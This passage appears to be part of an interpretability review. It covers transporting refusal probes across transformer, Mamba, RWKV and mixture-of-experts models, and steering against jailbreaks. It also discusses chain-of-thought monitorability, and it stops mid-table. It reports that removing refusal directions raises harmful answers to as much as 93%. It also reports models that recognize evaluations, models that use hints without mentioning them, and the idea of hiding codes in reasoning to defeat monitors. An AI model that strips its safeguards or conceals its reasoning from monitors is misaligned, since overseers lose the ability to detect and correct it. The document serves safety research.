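Bosco and Srinivasan trained a probe for harmful requests on Llama and rotated it into Falcon-Mamba, where it reached an AUROC of 1.00, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. The rotated probe did equally well on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with matching wording, where a classifier using only surface features scored 0.54. The rotated probe also scored 1.00 in RWKV-6 and Zamba2.

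Because perfect scores can hide differences, the probes were also tested on one category of harm at a time, with that category held out from both probe training and the fitting of the rotation. On discrimination, the hardest of the eight categories, the transported probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe 0.78. Both averaged 0.95 across all eight.

Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a rotation that had merely found the target's own axis would not produce this pattern, because it would contain no information about which categories are hard. But a probe along that axis would behave almost exactly like the target's own probe, so it would do badly on the same category. The test does show that the alignment generalizes to kinds of harm absent from the fit.

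As a control, they fitted the rotation on pairs of activations from different prompts, and the AUROC fell to 0.33. This drop suggests that the shuffling paired harmful prompts with harmless ones. If so, the control shows only that the fit needs pairs that keep the two groups separate. Shuffling within each group would preserve the average difference between the groups, so the probe might still have worked. A stricter test would fit the rotation on neutral text alone and check whether the harm probe still transfers.

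Transporting a direction from one model to another can be useful even if the explanation is uncertain. With only a few labeled prompts for Falcon-Mamba, a direction transported from Llama detected 74.2% of harmful prompts from an unfamiliar category, at a 5% false-alarm rate. A direction computed from the same labels alone detected 62.8%.

### Removing a transported direction

Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether the rotated refusal direction also controls refusals by suppressing it in each target and counting harmful answers to plain harmful requests, using Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. As a control, they repeated the test with a random direction perpendicular to the target's refusal direction.

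| Target and place | Source | Harmful answers, unchanged | Refusal direction suppressed | Random direction suppressed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

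The results for Falcon-Mamba are the clearest. Suppressing its own refusal direction led to 41.5% harmful answers, about the same as suppressing the transported directions, and the random control had no effect. In RWKV-6, suppressing a random direction alone raised harmful answers to 32.3%, so much of the effect there comes from disturbing the model in any way. Intervening on Zamba2's attention output had only a small effect, with overlapping confidence intervals.

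The evidence for transfer from Mamba models into transformers is less complete. When Bosco and Srinivasan rotated Falcon-Mamba's direction into Mistral and removed it, only 3.0% of the replies were coherent, so they don't count that result. Their successful transfers of this kind used the flexible map.

### Fresh outputs and the summed stream

Bosco and Srinivasan claim that, to steer a model, researchers must estimate the refusal direction from a block's fresh output, which is the term F(norm(h)) in the update h_next = h + F(norm(h)). The claim does not extend to detecting harm, since a probe on Llama's residual stream also detected it with an AUROC of 1.00.

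To test the claim, they amplified refusal directions at eight layers whenever a probe flagged a prompt as harmful. Without this defense, a common jailbreak succeeded against Falcon-Mamba 98% of the time. Amplifying a direction estimated from fresh outputs cut this to 6%. With a direction estimated in the residual stream and applied with the same magnitude, the rate was 100%, but most of these replies were broken, repetitive text that the judge counted as harmful. For Mistral, the success rate was 98% without the defense, 15% with the fresh-output direction and 48% with the residual-stream direction.

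Where they applied the direction mattered much less. Applying the fresh-output direction to the residual stream gave 6% in Falcon-Mamba and 23% in Mistral. This follows largely from the update formula, because adding a vector to F(norm(h)) adds the same vector to h_next. Each Falcon-Mamba layer has only one block, so changing the block's output and changing the residual stream are the same operation. In Mistral, the two differ in whether the same layer's feed-forward block receives the change.

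Directions estimated from the feed-forward output of Mistral and Llama also restored refusals. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so the effect doesn't depend on attention or on mixing information between positions.

The RWKV-6 results fit the account less well. Adding a steering vector four times as long as the residual stream left jailbreak success at 47.5%, and so did adding a random vector of the same length. In a pre-norm model, a vector that large should dominate the input to later blocks whatever its direction. One possible explanation is that the edit never reached those blocks. Paulo and colleagues changed the behavior of RWKV-v5 through its residual stream, so the RWKV-6 result needs an independent check.

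The steering also worked only for short replies. The main experiments capped replies at 64 tokens. At 256 tokens, only 10.5% of Falcon-Mamba's replies were coherent with the same setting, and no other strength tested produced replies that were both coherent and safe. A fixed refusal message triggered by the same probe worked as well as steering.

### Why earlier work succeeded in the residual stream

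Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, succeeded with directions estimated in the residual stream. The strength of the push may explain much of the disagreement. In Mistral, the residual stream vector is about 28 times as long as the attention output, so even a push that is small relative to the stream can far exceed what one block normally adds. When Bosco and Srinivasan reduced the push to 5% of the length of Llama's residual stream vector, the residual direction lowered jailbreak success from 27.5% to 7.5%, and every reply was coherent. At 10%, the text began to become incoherent.

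The number of layers steered may also matter. The residual stream changes gradually with depth, so directions estimated in it at eight layers are probably similar, and adding a vector of length α along each would shift the stream by nearly 8α in total. Directions from fresh outputs may differ more between layers. If they were perpendicular, the total would be only about 2.8α. Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their direction at one layer. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

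The residual stream also combines signals that are separate in component outputs before they are added to it. Bosco and Srinivasan computed a direction for the persona that a role-play jailbreak induces. In Mistral, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.74 in the residual stream and −0.11 at the attention output. Amplifying the refusal direction in the residual stream may therefore strengthen the persona too.

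The form of the edit could also matter. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that a concept's zero point need not be at zero activation, and tests a corresponding method on transformers and an RWKV-v5 model. In simplified notation, the edit is

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂ + (m · r̂) r̂ + αr

where m is the average activation on harmless requests, r is the refusal direction and r̂ is r scaled to length one. Suppose the average component along r̂ is 2.2 for harmless requests and 7.2 for harmful ones, so r has length 5. An activation with a component of 7 rises to 12 if one simply adds r, far above the usual range. The affine edit with α = 1 sets it to 7.2 instead. The paper reports that methods without the constant term sometimes made a model produce nonsense where the affine method steered it successfully.

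Bosco and Srinivasan's own transfers are further evidence that the residual stream contains usable information, because the directions they rotated into RWKV-6 and Zamba2 came from Llama's residual stream. Their results support the narrower claim that directions from fresh outputs tolerate a wider range of strengths. Researchers could test this by comparing both kinds of direction at one layer at a time, with the same push and with both ordinary and affine edits.

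### Other ways to steer state-space models

Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state directly, using vectors computed in the same way as for the residual stream. Adding one just before the reply could make RWKV write a story in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, though smaller than the sum of their separate effects. This may be because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

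*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* steers performance rather than refusal. Multiplying selected activations by 2 or 5 raised scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In the smallest Mamba model, the method selected 668 of 768 candidates in the chosen layer. A change this broad is good evidence that the layer affects performance, but weaker evidence of a narrow bottleneck.

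In Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan could also use the step size, which sets how strongly each token updates the state, to detect harm. But when they replaced the step size with a constant, the model refused about as often as before.

Training also affects whether steering can produce refusals. Codestral-Mamba, a code model with light safety training, had a harm signal with an AUROC of 1.00 but rarely refused harmful requests. Amplifying its refusal direction never produced refusals without garbling the text. Falcon-Mamba has a related architecture and could be steered, so the architecture alone is unlikely to be the obstacle.

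More elaborate methods can fail even when their directions are recomputed for each model. Amplifying refusal while suppressing the role-play persona lowered the success rate of one jailbreak on Falcon-Mamba from 81.5% to 17.5%. With recomputed directions, the same combination raised jailbreak success from 19% to 57% on RWKV-6 and from 0% to 8.3% on Zamba2.

### Refusal in mixture-of-experts models

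Mixture-of-experts models still use attention, so the residual-stream method applies unchanged. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested it on GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. With the refusal direction subtracted, the models gave harmful answers to 66% to 94% of harmful requests, depending on the model and system prompt.

They then computed separate directions from the outputs of individual experts. On average, a single expert's direction achieved 78% of the full direction's effect at the best layer and token position, and 54% at the full direction's location. These percentages include harmful answers that the models gave without steering. Unsteered OLMoE already answered 64% of the requests when it had no system prompt. Subtracting these baselines lowers the averages to about 73% and 45%. In Mixtral, a single expert's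 direction had no effect beyond the baseline at the full direction's location.

System prompts with safety instructions made expert-level steering at the fixed location less effective, especially in GPT-OSS and Mixtral. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention may produce refusals based on instructions in the prompt, while the experts produce refusals learned in training. They did not steer the attention blocks separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

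Researchers can also intervene on the router. Earlier studies identified "safety experts" that the router selects more often for harmful requests, and changed refusals by forcing the router to use or avoid them. Marbut and colleagues found that steering directions taken from these experts worked better than directions from randomly chosen experts in GPT-OSS, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. An expert that often processes harmful requests may help the model recognize harm without producing the refusal. Zhao and colleagues similarly found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in ordinary transformers.

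In a mixture-of-experts model, a change in routing could alter refusals without changing any expert's weights, so a monitor should record both the router's choices and the activations. A list of safety-related experts would have to be re-estimated after training that changes the router.

### Shared data or a shared solution?

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that different architectures share one representation of refusal. The evidence comes from a single preprint, mostly on models with about 7 billion parameters, and they had only one safety-trained RWKV-6 model to test. The models probably also learned from overlapping web text and similar examples of refusals. Arditi and colleagues found that base models distinguish harmful from harmless instructions before safety training, so similar pre-training data could explain much of the agreement across architectures.

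To separate the effects of data and architecture, researchers could train a transformer and a Mamba model on one corpus, and another of each on a second corpus that overlaps little with the first. The second corpus could be mostly in another language or contain far less text about dangerous activities. All four models should have the same tokenizer, size and safety training. Training each model again with a different random seed would show how well two models align when they share both data and architecture.

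The researchers would then fit rotations on neutral text, transport the refusal directions and repeat the causal tests. If shared data explains the agreement, a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same corpus should align well, while two transformers trained on different corpora should align poorly. If architecture matters more, the opposite should happen. Good alignment in both cases would support the claim that different models learn the same representation. Repeating the experiment with different safety data would test whether the agreement extends from recognizing harm to refusing.

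## Features as directions in the residual stream

Linear probes, steering vectors and the refusal direction all depend on the assumption that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Sparse autoencoders apply this assumption to thousands of concepts at once. Most of the evidence for it comes from transformers with one residual stream, and some new designs have several.

### The linear representation hypothesis

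A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as whether the text is in French. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a fixed direction φ in activation space. Barez and colleagues give two conditions that φ must meet. The projection φ · h of an activation h must approximately measure how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h must change the model's behavior accordingly. Probes test the first condition and steering tests the second.

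In the strong version of the hypothesis, all concepts work this way, so every activation is approximately a weighted sum

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α_m φ_m

where α_i is the strength of feature i. The weak version makes the claim only for some concepts. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since probes and steering often work but researchers have also found counterexamples.

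The superposition hypothesis adds that the number of features m is much larger than the number of dimensions d. At most d directions can all be perpendicular to each other, so the features must overlap.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has to fit three features into two dimensions. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), φ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then h is (1, 0) and the three projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the correct strengths. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, h is (0.5, 0.87) and the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The same step still identifies the active features, but at half their strength. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel out and h is zero, the same as when none are active. Superposition therefore works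 well only when few features are active at once.

Sparse autoencoders have a related ambiguity. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce the same activation h as strengths of 2, 2 and 1, so h alone can't show which is correct. The sparsity penalty favors the first answer because its strengths add up to less, which is a reasonable but unproven assumption about how models work.

Real models have many more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a great many features can share the space with little interference.

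In the example, the first coordinate responds to all three features. Researchers often find real neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and superposition would explain them. But Barez and colleagues caution that such neurons don't prove superposition, because they can also arise in a network with enough neurons for every feature.

### Features that need more than one direction

Days of the week repeat, so a model may arrange them in a circle instead of along a line. Engels and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues cite among the counterexamples, described circular features of this kind. If Monday is day 0, day k is at

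(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

and moving forward by some number of days is a rotation. The projections onto Monday's direction are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 would identify Monday perfectly, so a successful probe doesn't rule out a circle. Ablating Monday's direction would leave the second coordinate, which is 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday. To remove the day completely, researchers would have to remove both dimensions.

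Sparse autoencoders can also divide one concept among several entries. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes two forms of this problem. In feature splitting, several narrow entries each cover part of a broad concept. In absorption, a narrow entry replaces a broad one in some of the cases the broad one should cover. For example, an entry for weapons might stay at zero when the text mentions a rifle, because a separate entry for rifles already carries that information. A monitor that checks only the weapons entry would then miss the rifle.

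### Why a network would use directions

Some reasons for features to be linear apply to almost any neural network. Most layers begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, which amounts to projecting it onto a set of learned directions. The next layer can therefore directly use a feature stored as a direction, while other encodings may need an extra nonlinear step.

The output layer of a language model creates a similar incentive. The log-odds of token a against token b are

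(u_a − u_b) · h

where u_a and u_b are their rows in the unembedding matrix and h is the final normalized vector. To make a more likely than b by a given factor, the model has to move h by a given distance along a fixed direction. *Convergence Without Understanding* cites theoretical work by Jiang and colleagues (2024) that next-token prediction encourages linear representations. This applies to Mamba as well, since it has the same kind of output layer.

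Residual connections and normalization are more specific, but they don't require attention either. Residual connections add the outputs of many blocks, which suits features that also combine by addition. RMSNorm removes the length of the residual stream vector before each block, so a model can't use that length alone to encode information. Some recurrent networks lack this restriction, and Csordás and colleagues found small ones that used a vector's length instead of its direction to distinguish positions in a sequence.

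Attention adds a transformer-specific reason for features to be linear, because it compares positions using dot products of linear projections. The other reasons don't depend on attention, so linear features should persist if Mamba layers replace it. They would be less likely to persist in a design that dropped normalization or read the residual stream through nonlinear functions.

### Why some coordinates are special

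In a standard feed-forward block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the coordinates would change the result, so individual neurons can have their own meaning. Barez and colleagues call such a coordinate system a privileged basis. The residual stream has no built-in privileged basis, yet massive activations repeatedly appear in the same few channels.

The optimizer is one possible cause. Adam, the most common choice, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. If the first gradient for two parameters is (3, 1), Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. Rotating the coordinates so that the same gradient lies along the first axis gives (3.16, 0), and Adam then changes only the first parameter. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in both cases, but Adam takes different ones, so it can favor particular coordinates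 even if the architecture treats them all alike.

Muon, a newer optimizer, computes its update from a whole weight matrix and doesn't have this bias toward particular coordinates. Switching optimizers could therefore weaken special coordinates without changing the architecture. Methods based on directions should be less affected than methods based on individual channels.

### Matched features in Pythia and Mamba

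If linear features come from incentives that different architectures share, the architectures may also learn some of the same features. Wang and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. They trained one autoencoder after every layer, each with 24,576 entries, and ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature i they found the Mamba feature j whose activity was most similar:

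ρ_i = max_j corr(v_i, v_j)

Here v_i and v_j list the two features' strengths on every token. To put the scores in context, Wang and colleagues also compared Pythia with a Pythia model trained from another random seed, and compared two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model.

| Comparison with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---:|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia from another random seed | 0.76 |
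| Same Pythia model, another set of autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed. The matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Individual neurons hardly matched at all. Wang and colleagues report similar results for RWKV.

The comparison favors Mamba slightly because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidates to match. The models also shared a tokenizer and training data. Most pairs with correlations near 1 were simple features that responded to single tokens, such as punctuation marks or word endings, while more complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8.

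Some of the simple features may not require training. Different tokens have different embeddings even before training, so an autoencoder could find token features in an untrained model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders trained on randomized models sometimes had interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on trained models. A useful control would match Pythia's features with those of an untrained Mamba.

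The matches are good evidence that both architectures represent many simple properties in similar ways, but weaker evidence about abstract features such as deception. The transported refusal probes provide some evidence that the similarity extends to a more abstract feature, although those models probably also had overlapping training data.

### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They had to change two parts of the usual method, training separate autoencoders on activations from blanked-out and visible positions and adding the steering vector again in each pass.

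The autoencoders found features that a language model could describe well enough to predict when they would be active. Autoencoders trained on the base model also remained usable after instruction tuning. But the study did not match the features with those of ordinary language models, so it is evidence only that the method transfers, and whether the features do is untested. LLaDA is the stronger test because, unlike Dream, it did not start from the weights of an ordinary model.

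In some early layers, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction made the diffusion models better at predicting blanked-out tokens. A perfect reconstruction would leave the predictions unchanged, so this improvement is a sign of reconstruction error. The autoencoder may have removed noise, in which case the researchers analyzed a slightly different model from the original.

Steering was often more effective than in ordinary models. The researchers scored steering by combining the increase in the intended concept with the change in fluency. At layer 23, Dream scored 0.24 and Qwen 2.5 7B, the ordinary model they compared it with, scored 0.15. At layer 27, Dream scored 0.38 and Qwen scored −0.02, but Qwen scored higher at layer 14. Dream received the steering vector at every position in each of 30 passes, so repeated steering may explain much of its advantage.

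### Doubts about similarity scores

The broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, predicts that different models converge on similar representations as they improve, because they all learn about the same world. Barez and colleagues find less support for similar representations across models than for similar algorithms. They cite two 2026 papers, by Gröger and colleagues and by Koepke and colleagues, as evidence that results based on similarity scores are fragile.

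The standard score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run two models on the same n inputs, collect the activations in matrices X and Y with one row per input, and subtract each column's average. They then compute

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if both models place the inputs in the same pattern, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

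A few high-variance directions can dominate CKA. Suppose two models share one direction with a variance of 100, and each has 50 other directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other model's. Their CKA is 10,000/10,050, or about 0.995, even though they share only one of their 51 directions.

Too few inputs can also raise the score. For two independent sets of random noise, each with n inputs and d dimensions, CKA is roughly 1/(1 + n/d), which is 0.95 for 200 inputs and 4,000 dimensions. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, which reduces this effect, but a high score is still hard to interpret without a baseline.

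*Convergence Without Understanding* compares models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Trained models had an average centered kernel alignment (CKA, a measure of how similar their representations are) of 0.612, but untrained versions scored 0.864. A high CKA is therefore poor evidence that training made models alike.

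The models were also more similar on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most got right (0.830). If they became similar by learning the truth about the world, we would expect the opposite. Mathematics was the exception, with similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

### Agreement before and after the decision point

The study's most important result for safety is that the similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, averaged 0.875 before a "decision point" and 0.274 after it. The gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs of models. The paper concludes that models process their input similarly but produce their answers differently, so findings about early processing should transfer between models, but those about late reasoning probably won't.

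The "decision point" is the first layer where a linear probe can predict better than chance whether the model's answer will be correct. The probe may simply detect that a question is hard, before the model has chosen an answer, so the method doesn't establish that the model decides at that layer. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is difficult to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision point.

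Differences in late layers could also have causes other than reasoning. These layers prepare the next token, and models with different tokenizers may have to produce different tokens for the same answer. CKA can also fall if one model stretches some directions, even if a linear probe could still recover the same information from both models.

A second experiment in the paper shows why auditors need causal tests. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model's answers would be correct, only slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the corresponding directions changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the problems tested. The models therefore contained some shared information about correctness but made little use of it.

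An auditor who finds directions that reveal how one model reaches an answer has reason to find and test them again in every new model, because similarity is low after the decision point. The high similarity before that point is not enough to justify skipping this step for early layers, since untrained models also score highly.

### Reading the words a model might say

A method published in July 2026 gives each direction a meaning by linking it to a word. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer l they computed the matrix

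J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

The derivative describes how a small change in the residual stream at layer l and position t affects the final layer at the same position or a later one, t′. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. The lens then converts an activation into word probabilities:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens is the special case in which J_l leaves h unchanged. The Jacobian lens instead accounts for what later layers usually do with a direction, so it can produce readable words at earlier layers.

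In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". When they asked it to evaluate 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although the model wrote neither number.

To test whether such directions affect what the model reports, the researchers asked it to think of an item from a category and then name it. They split each concept's activation pattern into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, but replacing one item's lens part with another's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, with the change scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

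This is good evidence that a small part of the activation largely controls what the model can report. Some of the effect follows from the method, because it selects directions by their influence on output words. The lens also covers only single-token words, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

The lens could help with safety by revealing assessments that a model doesn't write down. In some tests it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", suggesting that the model recognized that it was being evaluated. Removing the corresponding representations sometimes led to harmful behavior that the model had not shown before.

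In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) applied the method to Gemma 3 4B, an open model. When they replaced one country's lens direction with another's, the model named the new country's capital for 73% of pairs, compared with 2% for logit lens directions at the same layer. The same kind of swap almost never worked for antonyms and translations, although copying the whole activation from another prompt worked at least 80% of the time. The activation therefore contained the necessary information in a form that the lens did not capture.

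Zahedi and colleagues also found words that the lens could read but the model didn't use, so a readable word is a clue about the model's reasoning that needs a causal test. To answer a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma has to identify Texas first. The lens could read "Texas" both at "Dallas" and at the position of the answer. For questions of this kind, changing the state or country at the city's name could redirect the answer in more than 90% of cases, while changing it at the answer's position had no such effect.

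The Jacobian lens needs a vector at each layer and position, a path for gradients from there to the output, and an unembedding matrix whose tokens are meaningful words. It doesn't need attention, so researchers should be able to compute it for Mamba, where gradients can pass through the recurrent state. In a mixture-of-experts model, ordinary gradients miss the effect of switching to a different expert. In a byte-level model, the lens would show single letters or fragments of characters instead of words. A diffusion model would require a new rule for which positions and passes to include. These predictions follow from the formula and still need testing.

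### When one stream becomes several

In a model with hyper-connections, H_pre combines the parallel residual streams into one input for each block, H_post distributes the block's output across the streams, and H_res mixes the streams. These matrices can depend on the input.

Suppose there are two streams, each holding one number, 4 and 2. If the block receives their average, its input is 3. Say its output is 1. H_res sets each stream to 80% of its old value plus 20% of the other's, which gives 3.6 and 2.4. H_post then adds all of the block's output to the first stream and half of it to the second, which gives 4.6 and 2.9.

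Mixing did not change their total, because 3.6 and 2.4 still add up to 6. In the manifold-constrained version, mixing always preserves the total because each column of H_res adds up to one. The total across streams therefore changes only when a block adds something, as in an ordinary residual stream.

The original definition of the logit lens doesn't apply to a model with several residual streams, because there is no single vector to pass to the unembedding matrix. If the model adds up its streams at the end, researchers can apply the lens to their total, but the total can lack information that blocks still use. For example, if two streams have values of 4 and −4, their total is zero, but a block that takes 90% of the first and 10% of the second receives 3.2.

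Direct attribution, which divides a prediction into contributions from each block, also needs a new definition. Li and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis of the refusal gap uses this method. In the manifold-constrained version, a block's contribution is its output multiplied by the sum of its H_post weights, again assuming the model adds up its streams at the end. Without the constraint, researchers would have to follow each output through all the later mixing. Researchers must also hold the mixing weights fixed, because changing the activations could change the weights.

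When a model has several residual streams, researchers have to choose which input to train a sparse autoencoder on, and each choice could produce a different dictionary of features. A single stream may miss features found in the others, and the sum of the streams can cancel features out. Joining the streams end to end preserves everything, but with four streams it makes the input four times as long. The input to one block is shorter, but it leaves out anything in the streams that the block doesn't receive.

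Steering and ablation require a similar choice. Suppose researchers remove the refusal direction from one stream, but another still has a component of 5 along it. With the mixing weights above, the next update gives the first stream a component of 1. Researchers would need to remove the direction from every stream, and even then later blocks could add it back. The same direction may work in every stream, since the model adds the streams together entry by entry and they therefore share one coordinate system.

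The Jacobian lens is easier to adapt to multiple streams. Researchers could compute one matrix for each stream, and the gradients would include the effects of mixing. Researchers can therefore redefine all these tools, but code written for a single stream may silently analyze only one of several.

### Removing and restoring streams

*Ablate and Rescue* tests how the streams share information in a manifold-constrained model with four streams and 781 million parameters. At one layer at a time, the researchers set two streams to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then restored one of the two streams and computed

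recovery = 1 − KL(one restored) / KL(both removed)

A recovery of 100% would mean that restoring the one stream repaired all the damage. The table shows averages over layers.

| Streams removed | Only the first restored | Only the second restored |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
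| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

In every pair that included stream 1, restoring it repaired less damage than restoring the other stream. Restoring stream 3 helped much more than restoring stream 1 even in layers where the streams' representations were highly similar, as measured by CKA. A researcher who analyzed only stream 1 could therefore miss much of what affects the model's predictions.

The paper interprets the high recoveries for streams 0 and 2 as a sign that they are redundant, meaning that each can replace much of what the other contributes. But two streams that each carry half of one signal could give a similar result, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small disturbance. If removing both halves causes a disturbance of 2 and damage of about 4, restoring one half would reduce the disturbance to 1 and the damage to about 1. The recovery would be about 75%, even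 though neither stream carries the whole signal. This calculation is only a rough guide, because setting whole streams to zero is not a small disturbance.

The evidence also comes from a single, fairly weak model. It passed a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so the researchers measured changes in its predictions rather than its accuracy. Restoring one stream at twice its normal strength could distinguish redundancy from a shared signal. If each stream carries half the signal, this should repair nearly all the damage. If the streams are redundant, doubling the strength should help little or even make the predictions worse.

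## Readable chains of thought and the depth of the network

Interpreting a residual stream takes special tools, but anyone can read a chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out as ordinary text before they answer. Developers can have a person or a second model check this text for signs of misbehavior. Monitorability is how well such checks work. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that in almost every setting, checking the chain of thought was substantially more effective than checking only the model's actions and final outputs.

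Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that transformers have to write down part of any sufficiently long reasoning. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measure that also applies to other architectures.

### The argument from bounded depth

Within a single pass, a transformer can't send information from a later layer back to an earlier one. In a 32-layer model, a result computed at layer 32 can affect further computation only through the token the model writes, which enters at layer 1 in the next pass. A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel but hardly lengthens the chain of dependent steps.

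The argument has four parts:

1. Between one written token and the next, a transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence.
2. Some tasks require more steps in sequence than that.
3. On these tasks, the model has to pass intermediate results through the text it writes.
4. The text means roughly what it says, so a reader can follow at least part of the reasoning.

The limit on steps comes from the architecture, and it disappears if later layers can send vectors back to earlier ones. Even in an ordinary transformer, the limit may be high. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that recent models increasingly combine several facts in a single pass. If a model can do three steps of a 30-step problem per pass, it has to write down only about ten intermediate results.

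Complexity theory supports the claim that some tasks need many sequential steps. Under widely believed conjectures, no low-depth circuit can solve certain problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a form of planning as an example. But a task that takes a person many steps may not require many steps from a network. A person adding 1,024 numbers one at a time performs 1,023 additions, while a network that adds them in pairs needs only ten rounds. A model may also skip the steps because it has memorized the answer.

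Harmful behavior may need little reasoning too. The LessWrong post *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires…* describes how Emmons and colleagues gave Gemini models science questions with hints. The models sometimes used simple hints without mentioning them, but when using a hint required real computation, the models that followed it reasoned about it openly. These results support the argument on difficult tasks, at least in one model family, but show that it gives little assurance on easy ones.

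Even if a model has to write out its intermediate results, it may leave out what a monitor is looking for. It could write down every step of a calculation without mentioning why it chose its goal. It could also use words differently from people. Pre-training on human text encourages a model to use words in their ordinary sense, but the architecture does not require it. If a model used ordinary words as a private code, its intermediate results would still pass through text, but a reader would learn nothing from them.

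To test whether a chain of thought contains a hidden code, researchers can paraphrase it. If the model depends only on the ordinary meaning, it should perform about as well with the new wording. Performance can also drop simply because the phrasing is unfamiliar, so in a 2025 study, Roger first fine-tuned the model lightly on both versions.

### How to count the steps

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through an interpretable step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the model as a circuit of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path. They count operations rather than layers because designs differ in what a layer contains. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

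A small example network has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The hidden layers use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies its four inputs by weights, adds the products in two rounds and applies ReLU, which takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds in the same way without ReLU, which takes 3 steps.

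The total is 9. If the network runs ten times, each time using its previous output as its input, the whole computation has a depth of 90. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if people can interpret each output, but 90 if they can't.

Formally, the depth belongs to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so researchers report the depth of a circuit they can construct, which is an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each model supports:

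| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---:|---:|
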